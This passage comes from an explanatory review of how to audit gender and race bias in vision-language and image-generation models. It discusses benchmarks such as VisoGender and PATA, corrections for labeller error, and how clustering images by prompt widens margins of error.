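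Critics also object that a real person's race can't be changed while everything else stays the same, because race affects upbringing, opportunities and treatment. Howard and colleagues agree, but reply that they are altering an image, not a person. Their reply is sound for the narrow question of whether visible markers change a model's output. But auditors still have to choose the markers, and the result applies only to that choice, such as letting hair vary with race but not clothing.

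### Tests with real photographs

Real photographs avoid the generator's stereotypes. Howard and colleagues repeated their toxicity test on PATA, a collection of 4,934 photographs in 24 kinds of scene, and all five open models again wrote the most toxic text about Black people. PATA's photographs don't come in matched sets, so the scenes may explain part of the difference between groups, but the agreement between the two tests makes it unlikely that synthetic images alone caused the first result.

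*VisoGender* (Hall, Abrantes et al., 2023) contains 690 photographs covering 23 occupations, with equal numbers of people who look masculine and feminine in each. One test has a model choose between captions such as "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient", and scores the choice against the photograph's label. The other has a model find pictures for a neutral caption, and counts how many men and women it returns.

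The two tests can give opposite results. When a picture showed one person, CLIP chose the right pronoun for about 99% of women and 85% of men. When it showed a man and a woman, the figures fell to about 54% and 19%, so CLIP often matched the pronoun to the wrong person. In the search test, CLIP's first ten results contained slightly more men than women, about 5.8 to 4.2. A developer who ran only the pronoun test would conclude that CLIP favoured women. In the captioning model BLIP-2, pronoun errors tended to reflect the gender balance of each job, with better results for men in jobs that employ few women.

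VisoGender leaves out jobs when the researchers couldn't find enough photographs of every gender combination, such as a female plumber with a male client. The missing jobs are likely to be the most strongly stereotyped, which is one reason to use synthetic pictures despite their faults.

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach and colleagues (2024) tested 22 open models, more than either of these studies. They showed the models 5,000 photographs of adults, after removing pictures that gave clues to the person's job. They asked whether each person had a certain trait or skill, or would suit one of 40 occupations, and offered the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". They used 648 variations for each group of questions so that the results would not depend on one wording.

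Even the most cautious series of models chose "unsure" only 31% of the time, although the pictures gave no basis for answering "yes" or "no". The models attributed negative traits such as "arrogant" more often to men. They also associated construction work and carpentry with men, and nursing and hairdressing with women. In the models with strong occupational bias, these associations closely matched the real workforce.

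The study measures the share of traits or jobs for which the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between women and men. For traits, the share was above 65% in every model. But with 2,500 photographs of each gender, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so the measure shows how widespread the differences are, not how large. The photographs of women and men also weren't matched, so if the women smiled more, a model could rate them as more pleasant without responding to gender.

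An audit should always report a bias score beside a measure of general performance, because a model can pass a bias test by becoming much worse at other tasks. One of the study's remedies, training a short prefix for the prompt, cut the share of occupations with significant bias from 56% to 15%, averaged over five models. It also cut their average score on a general test of image understanding from 0.60 to 0.24.

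### Labelling gender and race

Audits of generated images depend on a labeller, and even small errors matter when a group is rare. Suppose women are 5% of a model's engineers and the labeller gets 4% of people of each gender wrong. It will report 8.6% women, because it mislabels far more men than women. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the figure:

true share = (reported share − m) / (1 − m − w),

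where m is the share of men labelled as women and w the share of women labelled as men. In the example this gives 4.6 / 92, or 5%.

The labeller's error rates must be measured on the same kind of images the audit uses, and on a large enough sample. Gupta and Brown's check of 50 images found two disagreements, which is compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 13%. At 13%, the model whose images are 5% women would appear to draw nearly 17% women. Error rates may also differ by group. *Gender Shades* found higher rates for darker-skinned women, and an audit that uses such a labeller will be less accurate for the people it most needs to count correctly. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that companies named in *Gender Shades* later reduced those gaps substantially, which is a good argument for publishing audits but doesn't show that other labelling software is accurate.

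Skin tone is no easier to measure. Lighting and camera settings can shift a face's measured tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale. In the same study, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced people with darker measured skin than OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, but Gemini's people were mostly women, often wearing blush, which may account for some of the difference. The software that labelled race classified about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as white.

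Auditors now use language models for some of the labelling, which adds another source of bias. Howard and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which words in their lists were stereotypes. In a manual check, people agreed that 82% of the words it flagged were stereotypes. GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so its own results depended partly on its own labels.

Some people object to assigning gender or race from appearance at all. Doing so can misgender real people, and VisoGender points out that a model needs to recognise gender to do well on its benchmark, an ability that could also help a surveillance system. VisoGender prohibits training on its data and lets the people pictured correct their labels or ask for removal. Synthetic images avoid misgendering real people, but they usually rely on a narrow idea of how each group looks.

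If auditors refused to label people, they could not count most of these inequalities. It is better to label people but use the labels only for totals, describe them as perceived, and delete them from individual records after counting. Where people can describe themselves, as a stock-photo agency's models could, their own answers should replace the auditors' guesses.

### How many images and how many prompts

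With 100 independent images and a true share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.098,

or 9.8 percentage points. Gupta and Brown give this margin for each job and model. But their 100 images came from five prompts with 20 images each, and images from one prompt tend to resemble one another. If a prompt happens to suggest men, all 20 of its images lean the same way.

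Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per prompt and r is the correlation between images from the same prompt. With 20 images per prompt and an illustrative r of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 2.9, to about 17 points. The 100 images provide about as much information as 34 independent ones.

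| Prompts | Images per prompt | Total images | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 14.0 |

The last row shows that extra images hardly help when there are only five prompts. An audit with five prompts could never show that a model is within ten points of an equal split, however many images the auditor generated, so adding new prompt wordings is more useful than generating more images.

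The correlation between images from the same prompt can be far higher than 0.1. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* generated 400 images with GPT Image 1.5 for each of four phrases. Men made up 99.2% of the results for "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone", which implies a correlation of about 0.45. Treating the 1,600 images as independent gives an estimate of 70.6% men, with a margin of error of about two points. That margin is correct if an auditor cares only about those four phrases, but for neutral wording in general it is at least 30 points. Gemini was more consistent, with women making up 86.5% to 99.5% of the images for each phrase.

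Tests of image input have the same structure, with scenes in place of prompts. The 120 responses behind a PAIRS score come from only 20 scenes, and repeating the questions wouldn't add more scenes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of text models given medical cases, recommends reporting two figures that would improve most image audits. These are the noise floor, which is how much a model's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. The audit also compares answers generated with the same random seed, so that less of the difference between the answers for two patients is due to chance. It found no racial or sex disparity in the open models' pain assessments, but cautions that this result applies only to that task.

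### Current systems and what outsiders cannot test

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) compares 13 image generators using a benchmark made by the company Aymara. Men appeared in 93.0% of the images for jobs stereotyped as male, 22.5% for jobs stereotyped as female and 68.3% for other jobs. Contreras calls this amplification, although the comparison is with the share of men in the workforce. The overall share of men ranged from 46.7% in one model to 73.3% in another, and Contreras concludes that strong bias is a design choice.

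That conclusion is plausible, but the range overstates the differences between models. The study scored 965 images, or about 74 per model. With samples that small, the highest and lowest scores of 13 identical models would differ by roughly 15 to 20 points by chance alone. The observed range is 26.6 points, so the models probably do differ.

This audit and the audit of Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 both examine images that models generate. The main counterfactual results on how models respond to input images come from models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a better guide to method than to how the newest systems behave.

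Developers can fill some of these gaps in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's image generator improved on DALL-E 3, which is useful, but users can't judge from this how far the new model is from any target. To show this, a card has to give the baseline, the prompts, the labeller's error rate and the margin of error. It should cover image input as well as output.

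An outsider without the training data can measure exaggeration but not amplification. Even an auditor who had the training images would need their captions to find images that fairly match each prompt. Outsiders also can't usually tell which part of a commercial system caused a result. Howard and colleagues could test the language models inside open systems separately, but could only guess why GPT-4o refused. Girrbach and colleagues' method needs the probability of each possible answer, which companies generally don't provide.

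An outsider can still test whether perceived gender or race changes a model's answers or how often it refuses to answer. The test has to use the version that people use, because compressing a model to reduce the computing power it needs might change its biases. *LVLM-Compress-Bench* (2025) applied PAIRS to compressed models for this reason. The PAIRS images are public, so newer models may have trained on them. An auditor should therefore keep some scenes unpublished and replace them once a developer has seen the results.
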